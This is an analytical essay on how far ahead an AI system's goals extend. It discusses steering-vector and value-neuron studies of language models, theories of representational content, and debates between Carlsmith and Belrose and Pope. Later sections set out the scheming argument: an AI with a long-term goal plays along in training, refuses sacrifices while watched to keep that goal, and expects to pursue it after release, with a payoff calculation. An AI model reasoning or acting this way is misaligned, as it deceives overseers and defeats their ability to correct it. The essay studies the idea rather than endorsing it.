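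Mráz and Shenk ran a harder test of such a vector. They built theirs from short-term and long-term answers to questions about topics such as project roadmaps, then applied it to questions about money. In each, a user asks whether to take one sum now or another after a delay. The delays ranged from an hour to ten years, and the later sum was between 1 and 100 times the immediate one.

| Steering at layer 40 | Chose the later sum | Later sum that matched \$100 now, averaged over delays |
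|---|---|---|
| Towards the short term | 36% | \$834 |
| None | 55% | \$267 |
| Towards the long term | 80% | \$112 |

Most of the change came at the longest delays. For a ten-year wait, the model under short-term steering always told the user to take the money now, even when the later sum was a hundred times larger.

The added vector was up to about two thirds as long as the model's own activations, so any disturbance of that size might have changed the answers. Mráz and Shenk tested this with random vectors of the same length, perpendicular to $d$. On held-out questions of the original kind, the random vectors moved the share of long-term choices by at most 5.6 percentage points. Steering in opposite directions with the real vector produced a 59-point gap at the most responsive layer. On the money questions, random vectors had smaller effects with no consistent direction.

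The control shows that the vector's direction matters, but not that the direction represents time. A random vector carries no patience, abstraction or urgency, so comparing against one can't show which of these the steering vector carries. The result on money makes it likely that patience is part of the mixture. Mráz and Shenk also steered the model while it planned 180 trips for a travel benchmark. Moderate long-term steering raised the share of common-sense checks that the itineraries passed, and short-term steering lowered it. It isn't known which checks changed, but patience about money has no obvious bearing on whether an itinerary makes sense, so the vector may also have made the model's planning more systematic. The study didn't compare steering with prompting, and a prompt to think about the long term might have had the same effects.

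### A value signal that ends with the answer

Neither of these studies looked for anything that predicts reward. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for exactly that, mostly in models working on mathematics problems. The value they had in mind is

$$V(s_t) = \mathbb{E}[\,r(s_T) \mid s_t\,],$$

where $s_t$ is the question plus the answer so far, and the reward $r(s_T)$ is 1 if the finished answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. They trained a small network to estimate this value from a language model's activations. Training used temporal difference learning, with each token as one step.

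Xu and colleagues then removed the probe's inputs in groups, starting with those that had the smallest weights. The predictions hardly got worse until fewer than 1% of the inputs were left. They call these remaining inputs value neurons, where a neuron is a single number in the list of activations. In two models that developers had trained separately from the same base, the value neurons overlapped more than chance would predict, so some of them may come from the base model rather than from a critic used in training.

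The signal is modest at the start of an answer. From the question alone, the value neurons ranked a problem the model would solve above one it wouldn't 67% of the time, averaged over four models and two benchmarks. Ranking by question length was correct 62% of the time, and in the smallest of the four models it was more accurate than the neurons. By the end of the answer, the neurons' accuracy was mostly above 80%.

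Xu and colleagues tested whether the neurons matter by setting the top 1% in a single layer to zero. In one 7-billion-parameter model, this cut accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 75% to 37% at layer 2 and to 1% at layer 5. Zeroing the same number of random neurons made almost no difference. Zeroing the top neurons at layer 2 also lowered scores on other reasoning tests but had little effect on factual recall, where one score rose by 4 points and another fell by 3.

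They call this evidence preliminary, partly because the chosen neurons might overlap with those that have unusually large activations, and zeroing those could break the model for reasons unrelated to value. Zeroing would also ruin the answers if the chosen neurons help with the reasoning itself, whether or not the model ever uses them to estimate its chance of success. A more informative test would be to raise the predicted value of one line of reasoning and see whether the model then chooses it more often.

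In another experiment, the researchers trained a second probe to detect changes in the expected chance of success. At each paragraph, the model wrote four candidate continuations and a program kept the one the probe scored highest. Average accuracy was 72%, compared with 66% when the program picked at random. The signal is therefore good enough to guide a search, but because the researchers added the selection step themselves, the experiment doesn't show that the model uses the signal when it writes without that step.

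The return horizon of this value signal is the current response, because nothing counts after a checker marks the model's answer. The signal could still depend on features about the distant future, as the firm's quarterly estimate did. But Xu and colleagues mainly used mathematics, science questions and coding, where the distant future doesn't affect whether an answer is right.

### What counts as pursuing an outcome

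Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that a model can represent how far away a horizon is. The money questions also show that a model tends to favour later payoffs when asked, and that researchers can shift this tendency. Pursuing a distant outcome requires more than representing a horizon and favouring later payoffs. A model pursuing the firm's success in ten years would, over many decisions, choose its actions partly for their effects on the firm at that date. It would also change its methods if it learned that they didn't work, as the woman at the bog would switch from ditches to moss.

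None of the experiments looked for this. The models answered single questions, and no money changed hands. In the study by Mráz and Shenk, even the hypothetical offer was made to a user, who asked the model what to do with it. A model whose goal scope was one reply, and whose only goal was a high rating for it, could recommend the later sum because raters think patience is sensible.

The reverse can happen too. A model that could be making careful ten-year plans for a firm might still tell a user who is behind on the rent to take the \$100 today, because it has no stake in that user's savings. Its discount rate on the questionnaire would then look steep despite its long-term goal for the firm.

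A steering vector that makes a model recommend later sums of money might also lead it to choose long-term investments for the firm. This wouldn't show that the model has a goal of helping the firm, because the vector might only make it favour whatever sounds strategic. To tell the two apart, an engineer would have to offer the model a plan that sounds strategic but that the model correctly predicts would ruin the firm, and test whether steering makes it more likely to accept.

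### Two signals in one model

None of the studies ran the experiment most relevant to the firm's program, which is to find a value signal and a feature about the distant future in the same model, then change one while holding the other fixed. A brief search in October 2026 found no study that had done this.

Suppose the firm's language model has an internal forecast $h$ of the firm's ten-year prospects and an internal estimate $v$ of this quarter's profit. Let $y$ be the log odds that it refuses to sell the patent. As a first approximation,

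$$v = c\,h + n, \qquad y = a\,v + b\,h,$$

where $n$ stands for everything else that affects the quarterly estimate. If the engineer raises $h$ by one unit and lets the rest of the network respond, $y$ changes by $b + ac$. If she holds $v$ at its old value while she raises $h$, $y$ changes by $b$ alone. Changing $v$ while $h$ stays fixed gives her $a$.

Suppose the first change is 1.2. If it drops to 0 once she fixes $v$, the long-run forecast affects the decision only by raising the quarterly estimate, as in the firm's original program. If it stays at 1.2, the forecast affects the decision in some way other than through the estimate. As in the regression, she should also supply the quarter's exact profit, this time in the prompt. If $c$ stays above zero when the prompt includes the exact figure and the model uses it, the estimate is responding to the distant future itself.

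One signal can be held fixed only if it can be separated from the other. *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models* (2026) gives some evidence that this is possible, in models that track two timers at once. Removing the activity that encoded one timer weakened the readout of that timer by 75 to 85%. It weakened the readout of the other by only 0.15% when a timer had three possible values, and by about 5% when it had 51. However, neither variable was a prediction of reward.

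Rios-Sialer and colleagues came closer when they gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 short chains of arithmetic, some with planted errors, and trained a second probe to tell whether the chain so far contained a mistake. This is related to the value signal that Xu and colleagues found, since a chain with a mistake is less likely to end in a correct answer. The probe was about 95% accurate across layers 19 to 31, in the same region as the time horizon, and its direction was nearly perpendicular to the one for time. The researchers suggest steering along both directions at once, but they didn't try it. The separation may not be complete, because the probe for time also detected errors better than chance, with 73% accuracy at layer 10. Some of what the model encodes about errors might therefore still vary when its position along a single direction is held fixed.

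Layer order could be another obstacle. Xu and colleagues zeroed value neurons in layers 2 to 5, whereas the time signal in the 4-billion-parameter model only became strong from about layer 17. Information flows from earlier layers to later ones, so if one model had both signals at these depths, changing its horizon at layer 20 couldn't affect a value neuron at layer 3 until the model had generated another token. The engineer would first need to find a value signal in the later layers.

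## What would make a goal reach beyond the return horizon

Suppose the engineer finds both signals in the firm's language model and measures how much each affects the patent decision. People who accept all her measurements can still disagree about how far ahead the model's goal extends, because they have different views of what determines a goal's scope.

The firm's original program is the simplest case for comparing their views. It predicts only thirteen weeks of profit, yet it rejects a patent sale that would raise the quarter's profit by one unit and lower prospects by two.

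| View | What fixes goal scope | Scope of the firm's program |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon view | The return that the value function is meant to predict | Thirteen weeks |
| Content view | The outcomes that the scored features are about | Ten years, if the feature really is about the firm in ten years |
| Trade-off view | Whether the system would give up near reward for a distant outcome | Depends on what it does when it has the quarter's exact profit |
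| Goal reductionism | Nothing beyond the system's pattern of choices | Whatever description best fits those choices |

### Prospects as a sign of a good quarter

The case for the horizon view is that training gave weight to prospects only because they predicted how the quarter would go. A shopper who squeezes avocados wants ripe fruit and uses softness as a sign of it, so he would stop squeezing if softness no longer went with ripeness. Likewise, if good prospects no longer went with good quarters, further training would remove that weight.

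But the shopper can want ripe fruit because she has some idea of ripeness apart from how the skin feels. The firm's program has only a score, and it picks the plan that raises that score most. The quarter's true profit was in the training data, but it isn't represented in the program when the program chooses a plan. Anyone who says the program wants that profit is attributing the designers' aim to it.

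The unit of time is also a problem. Carlsmith points out that an AI in training may measure time in simulated steps, tokens or clicks, none of which translates neatly into calendar time. An assistant might learn that it has to finish a task within 100 clicks, while the user takes a week between messages. The firm's program adds up profit over thirteen steps. If the firm later made each step a month long, the same program would add up more than a year of profit. Carlsmith thinks this uncertainty makes goals that outlast the episode somewhat more likely, because a goal confined to the episode has to be confined in calendar time.

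### What the prospects feature is about

The content view needs to explain why a number inside a program is about one thing and not another. Philosophers have long asked the same question about thoughts. Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, describes representations as entities inside a human, animal or artificial system that stand for something else, often something outside it. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, says there is no agreed account of what gives representations their content. He mentions a dispute over whether infants represent other people's beliefs or just keep track of their behaviour. Such disputes often continue after researchers agree on what an infant responds to and does.

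Some theories use the information a state carries to explain what the state is about. In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), Fred Dretske argued that a signal carries the information that something is so only if the signal, together with what the receiver already knows, makes it certain. No feature of a firm today meets that standard for anything ten years away. A looser standard would require only that the signal make the outcome more likely. By that standard, the prospects feature carries information about the firm in ten years, the coming quarter, and the patents the firm holds today, so information alone doesn't determine which of these the feature is about.

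It also makes mistakes hard to explain. Suppose a forged patent certificate raises the feature as much as a real one. If the feature is about whatever raises it, it is about "good prospects or forged certificates", so its response to the forgery isn't a mistake. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, and *Teleological Functionalism* (1997), a doctoral dissertation, takes it as the starting point for bringing in biological functions.

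Supporters of theories based on functions usually hold that an item's function is what past selection favoured it, or earlier items of its type, for doing (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*). Karen Neander defines a bodily organ's function as something that organs of its type did that helped an organism's ancestors leave descendants, and that explains why natural selection favoured the genes behind the organ. A damaged pineal gland therefore still has the function of secreting melatonin, even if it can't secrete any. In the same way, a representation can have a content that it fails to match, so on these theories the forged certificate causes a mistake. Godfrey-Smith (1998), in *Semantics, teleological (teleosemantics)*, counts the ability to explain error as an advantage of these theories.

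Natural selection didn't shape the firm's program, but learning may be similar enough to give its features functions. According to the encyclopedia, Dretske later appealed to functions that come from conditioning, and Ruth Millikan allowed functions to arise from the selection of ideas and practices that people copy. Shea includes learning with feedback among the processes that can produce a function. In the firm's program, each update strengthened the weight on prospects because prospects had reduced the error in a quarterly prediction. No update depended on whether the feature also matched the firm's fortunes in year ten.

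So a theory of selected function may well imply that the "ten-year" feature isn't about the next ten years. What it is about instead depends on the version of the theory. Millikan looks mainly at the mechanisms that use a state. The part of the program that uses this feature relies on it to accompany good quarters, so the feature would be about good quarters. On Neander's version, which looks mainly at the mechanisms that produce a state, it would be about patents and loyal customers, because those are what the part that produces it responds to. The firm's program is a good example of the usual complaint about such theories, which according to PhilPapers' *Teleological accounts of mental content* is that functions aren't definite enough to pick out one content.

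The answer changes if the company first trained the feature on firms' ten-year outcomes and later reused it for quarterly predictions.

| How the feature arose | What it carries information about | What training selected it to track |
|---|---|---|
| Training on quarterly profit alone | Year ten, the coming quarter, today's patents | The coming quarter, or the present facts that predict it |
| Training on ten-year records, then reuse | Year ten, the coming quarter, today's patents | The firm ten years on |

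In principle, both routes could end in exactly the same numbers, and the two programs would then make the same choice in every situation. But if selection determines a goal's content and content determines its scope, one program would have a goal that reaches thirteen weeks or less and the other a goal that reaches ten years. Supporters of these theories generally accept the parallel result for people, that two physically identical people can have thoughts about different things. Godfrey-Smith notes that this dependence on history makes the theories controversial. It is especially awkward here because people who ask about goal scope usually want to know what a system will do.

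A test that doesn't depend on history might help with part of the problem. According to Lance Balthazar's abstract on PhilArchive, Peter Schulte extends Neander's theory by giving perceptual constancy a central role. We see a shirt as the same blue in sunlight and in shade, which suggests that vision represents the shirt's colour and not the changing light that reaches the eye. The engineer could check whether the feature takes the same value for a drug company with strong patents and a café chain with loyal customers when their prospects are equal. If it does, the feature probably doesn't represent patents alone. The check wouldn't show whether it represents year ten or the coming quarter, though, because the same evidence points to both. There may also be no single theory that suits every system. Shea, in *Naturalising Representational Content*, argues for pluralism about what fixes content.

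Knowing what the feature represents wouldn't tell us whether the program has a goal about it. Most of this literature concerns belief-like representations, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's notes to that article, and a goal is more like a desire. A weather app can contain a number about tomorrow's rain without having a goal about rain. The prospects feature looks more like a desire because the program picks plans that raise the feature's value, but that value can rise without the firm's actual future improving.

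*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) illustrates the gap with a hospital's planning system. The system asks a language model for $N$ operation plans, has a classifier estimate the chance that each would lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest estimate. With a moderate $N$, the result depends as much on which plans the language model tends to propose as on the classifier. With a huge $N$, Belrose and Pope expect the system to find plans that fool the classifier, such as having the staff clean the operating room constantly and never operate, rather than brilliant new ways of avoiding lawsuits. Similarly, if the firm's program searched through millions of plans, it might settle on filing thousands of worthless patents. That would ruin the firm's ten-year prospects even if the feature were about those prospects on every theory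 of content.

### Supplying the quarter's exact profit

If prospects matter to the program only as a sign of the quarter's profit, they should stop mattering once it has the profit itself. In statistical terms, the exact figure should screen off prospects from the score. With $x_1$ for the quarter's profit and $x_2$ for prospects, as in the regression, this means

$$V(x_1, x_2) = V(x_1, x_2') \quad \text{for any two values } x_2 \text{ and } x_2'.$$

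The result of this test depends on whether the program can learn from the new figure.

Suppose first that the program's weights are frozen. The engineer replaces the noisy order book with the exact profit, but the program cannot detect that this input is now reliable. It still gives profit a weight of 0.26 and prospects a weight of 0.59, so it still doesn't sell the patent and fails the screening-off test completely.

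Now let it go on learning from ordinary firms with the exact figure as an input. Each update moves the weights $\mathbf{w}$ by

$$\mathbf{w} \leftarrow \mathbf{w} + 0.1\,\mathbb{E}\big[(x_1 - V)\,\phi\big],$$

where $\phi$ is the pair of inputs $(x_1, x_2)$ and the average runs over many firms. With a correlation of 0.8 between profit and prospects, as before, the weights change as follows.

| Updates with the exact figure | Weight on profit | Weight on prospects | Change in score from selling the patent |
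|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.26 | 0.59 | −0.91 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.53 | −0.61 |
| 50 | 0.76 | 0.24 | +0.28 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.09 | +0.74 |
| 200 | 0.99 | 0.01 | +0.97 |

The program starts to favour selling at the 34th update, even if the data contains no patent sales. The change takes a while because profit and prospects usually rise and fall together, so the old and new weights give similar predictions for most firms.

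A supporter of the horizon view can correctly say that the frozen program is making a mistake that more training would fix. But without more training, the program will keep protecting the firm's prospects for as long as it runs, even when this hurts the quarter's results. In practice, then, the answer depends on whether the program is still learning.

This division is less clear for more capable systems. A network trained on both audited and unaudited figures, labeled as such, could learn to rely on prospects only when the figure is unaudited. It would then pass the test at once with frozen weights. A language model might do the same if a sentence in its prompt labeled the figure as audited. If such a system clearly uses the exact figure elsewhere but still gives weight to prospects here, we can no longer explain this by saying that it needs them to estimate the quarter.

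### What the system would give up

On the trade-off view, a system's scope reaches ten years if it chooses a plan for its effects in year ten, even though it expects the plan to lower its near-term reward. The view is appealing because we believe that people care about the distant future when they make sacrifices for it.

The frozen program seems to qualify. Given the exact profit figure, it will give up as much as 2.2 units of this quarter's profit for one unit of prospects (0.59 divided by 0.26). Whether it expects to lose anything is less clear, because its only forecast of the quarter is the score, which rises when it makes this trade. A language model that writes "this will cost us a million by March, but it secures the firm's position for a decade" and then goes ahead is a much clearer case, provided that changing the forecast in that sentence would change the decision.

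Taken strictly, the view also misses some long-term goals. Imagine a program whose score is $x_1 + 0.001\,x_2$. It gives up almost nothing this quarter for year ten. But when two plans are expected to do equally well this quarter, it picks the one that is better in the long run, and over many decisions that could change the firm considerably. So the engineer should test which plan the system picks when near reward is equal, as well as how much near reward it will give up.

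She should also try more than one route to the same outcome. Suppose the program won't sell a patent for less than two units of profit but will cancel staff training for a tenth of a unit, although it predicts that both would harm the firm's prospects equally. Then it seems to have a habit about patents rather than a concern for the firm in ten years. Carlsmith similarly distinguishes clean goal-directedness, in which a goal is separate from the machinery that pursues it, from a messy kind that comes out of many local habits and impulses. He thinks people are somewhere in between, since they can reason through a task they have never seen but also take a cookie because they walked past the jar. Varied tasks favour explicit reasoning about goals, while the need for speed in a familiar setting favours habits. A messy system might consider effects years ahead when deciding about patents but only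 days ahead when deciding about staff.

The reason a system gives up profit this quarter also matters. If it does so because it expects an overseer to approve, its goal scope is still a single step.

### Ten minutes or all time

Reward often doesn't determine how far into the future a goal extends, even when the goal is perfectly clean. Carlsmith describes two coin collectors, one whose goal covers ten minutes and one whose goal covers all time. Whether training can distinguish them depends on the choices it includes.

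| Options | Ten-minute goal picks | All-time goal picks | Reward in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 coins or 5 coins, with none later either way | 8 coins | 8 coins | 8 for both |
| 8 coins and none later, or 8 coins and 20 later | Either | 8 coins and 20 later | 8 for both |
| 8 coins and none later, or 3 coins and 100 later | 8 coins | 3 coins and 100 later | 8 for the ten-minute goal, 3 for the all-time goal |

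Only the last kind of choice can lead training to favor the ten-minute goal. In the second kind, the two versions can behave differently, but both options earn the same reward, so training can't penalize the difference.

Carlsmith gives one argument for expecting the all-time version and one against. The argument for it is that goals don't come with time limits by default. A model trained to solve mathematics problems in five minutes might learn to want the problem solved, and making it indifferent to what happens after five minutes could take extra work. The argument against it is that training penalizes a longer-term goal whenever that goal reduces reward within the episode. He imagines the mathematics model spending its five minutes on a passionate letter urging the world to solve the problem within the next century, because it calculates that this makes an eventual solution more likely.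 The model gets no reward, and training makes it less likely to do this again.

Developers can use the penalty on purpose. Carlsmith suggests offering the AI coins later if it gives up coins now, and training against every acceptance. For the firm, developers would include many choices in which a loss this quarter improves later prospects, and correct the program whenever it takes the loss. Carlsmith is optimistic about this method as long as the AI doesn't understand that it is in training.

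Once the AI does understand, the method may stop working. Suppose the all-time version faces the last choice in the table and expects that taking the 3 coins would lead training to remove its goal. It would get 103 coins and nothing further that it now values. If it takes the 8 instead, it may keep its goal and have some chance $p$ of collecting, say, 10,000 coins after release. Playing along is better whenever

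$$8 + 10{,}000\,p > 103,$$

which holds for any $p$ above about 1%. An AI with this goal therefore picks the 8 coins, earns full reward, and looks exactly like the version with the ten-minute goal. This is Carlsmith's exception to the penalty argument, and it also weakens the trade-off view as a practical test, because the system with the longest goal may be the one that most reliably refuses to sacrifice anything while somebody is watching.

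In a comment on Belrose and Pope's essay, Byrnes says that every goal is compatible with good performance in training, since the best way to serve any goal is to give the right answers until training ends. He adds that this kind of scheming is far beyond the abilities of the agents that played CoinRun, and he isn't sure scheming is a good way to think about current language models.

The calculation also assumes that playing along protects the goal, which Carlsmith doubts. Training keeps adjusting the AI after it starts to play along, and its goal could drift because almost any long-term goal would now produce the same behaviour. An AI that had the long-term goal and knew it was in training, but hadn't yet started to play along, could still lose the goal through such offers.

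Training might even create a long-term goal because having one gives the AI a reason to play along with training. Carlsmith's example is an AI with a slightly wrong short-term goal, such as satisfying its curiosity during the episode, which costs it some reward. If its curiosity extended over years, it would have a reason to earn full reward now, so the change would improve its performance. But training changes a network in tiny steps, and each step has to help. Carlsmith compares this with a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family in the near future. It is hard to think of a tiny change to his brain that would make him care mainly about the far future. Extending the AI's curiosity slightly might not help at all if the curiosity still ended before the AI could escape correction. Carlsmith doesn't rule this out, because intuitions about what small steps can produce have been wrong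 before, as with the evolution of the eye.

Reflection could also lead an AI to long-term goals, though less directly. The AI might start with a mix of impulses that favour coins, none with a definite time limit, and later work out what it "really wants". Some people have arrived at very long-term goals this way. Carlsmith warns against expecting the same of AI systems, since many thoughtful people reflect and still care mostly about the near future.

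Developers would face the same ambiguity on a larger scale if they rewarded a model now for actions they expect to succeed years later. Carlsmith points out that they may be unable to tell whether those actions will also do a lot of harm outside the company, which they could take into account if they waited for the results before giving the reward. So the model could earn the same reward whether it learned to want success regardless of harm to others or only success without such harm.

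### Whether there is a further fact

So far we have assumed that the program has a goal whose scope we could get right or wrong. Belrose and Pope call the strong form of this assumption goal realism, the view that goals are explanatorily fundamental, so an AI behaves as it does because of a goal inside it. They associate it with the idea of a "goal slot", in which someone could replace the goal and the rest of the system would smoothly pursue the new one. They favour goal reductionism, the view that talk about goals is a way of sorting patterns of behaviour. On this view, an AI learns many habits that different situations trigger, and it may or may not be useful to sum them up as a goal.

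Belrose and Pope base one of their arguments on a puzzle that the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised about frogs. A frog snaps at flies, and the small black dots in its pond are usually flies. Snapping at dots catches just as many flies as snapping at flies, so natural selection can't have favoured one aim over the other. Fodor thought this was a serious problem for the theory of natural selection. Belrose and Pope, following Alex Rosenberg, conclude that he was wrong to assume that the frog has an exact aim for selection to determine. They would presumably also say that an AI has no exact aim between "coins in ten minutes" and "coins over all time" if it has never faced a choice between them and has no settled tendency to choose either.

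The firm's program ranks plans by 0.26 times measured profit plus 0.59 times prospects. This formula predicts every choice the program makes with its present weights. According to reductionism, there is no further fact about whether the program *really* wants a good quarter or a good decade.

Critics of the essay replied that goals often do explain behaviour. A woman buys a ticket to New York because she wants to go there, and she represents both the trip and how the ticket makes it possible. If the flight sold out, the same representation would lead her to look up trains. A list of her habits would omit this connection between the two actions. An AI that reasoned about year ten as explicitly as she reasons about New York would seem to have a long-term goal in just as full a sense. Belrose and Pope argued that a system's inner objective may not describe what it does, and their example of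 a hospital planner supports this claim. But that planner only ranks finished plans by their superficial features, without representing a lawsuit-free future and working out how to get there.

Other critics questioned how much behaviour the reductionist has to count. Belrose and Pope write that training only has to produce systems that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet, and that such systems are aimed at the right things "in every sense that matters in practice". One commenter asked whether this covers situations that arise only after training, and gave the low birth rates in South Korea and China as an example. Evolution shaped people to reproduce well enough in past conditions, but many people now choose not to have children.

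The reductionist position doesn't rule out the differences in goal scope that matter for scheming, which are those that show up only after release. In a footnote, Belrose and Pope say that a goal can't change without a change in behaviour in some *possible* scenario. By that standard, the two coin collectors have different goals even if they earn the same reward on every day of training, because one of them would take the 3 coins if it thought nobody would correct it.

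Belrose and Pope have other reasons for putting the chance of spontaneous scheming at perhaps 0.1% or less. They mainly argue against the claim that training will probably produce a schemer because most possible goals lead to scheming. Belrose later explained that the section on goal realism was "an argument in the alternative", meant for readers who still accept some version of this counting argument. Someone could therefore reject reductionism and agree with the rest of the essay, or accept reductionism and still worry about what a system would do in untested situations.

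Reductionists and those who hold the trade-off view would run much the same experiments but disagree about what counts as an answer. Suppose the program gives up profit for prospects when patents are involved but not when staff are, refuses a sale while its weights are frozen, and accepts it after 34 updates. On the trade-off view, the engineer still has to decide whether this amounts to acting for the firm's long-run success. A reductionist would count a list of these behaviors, with a description of how they change with further learning, as a complete answer.
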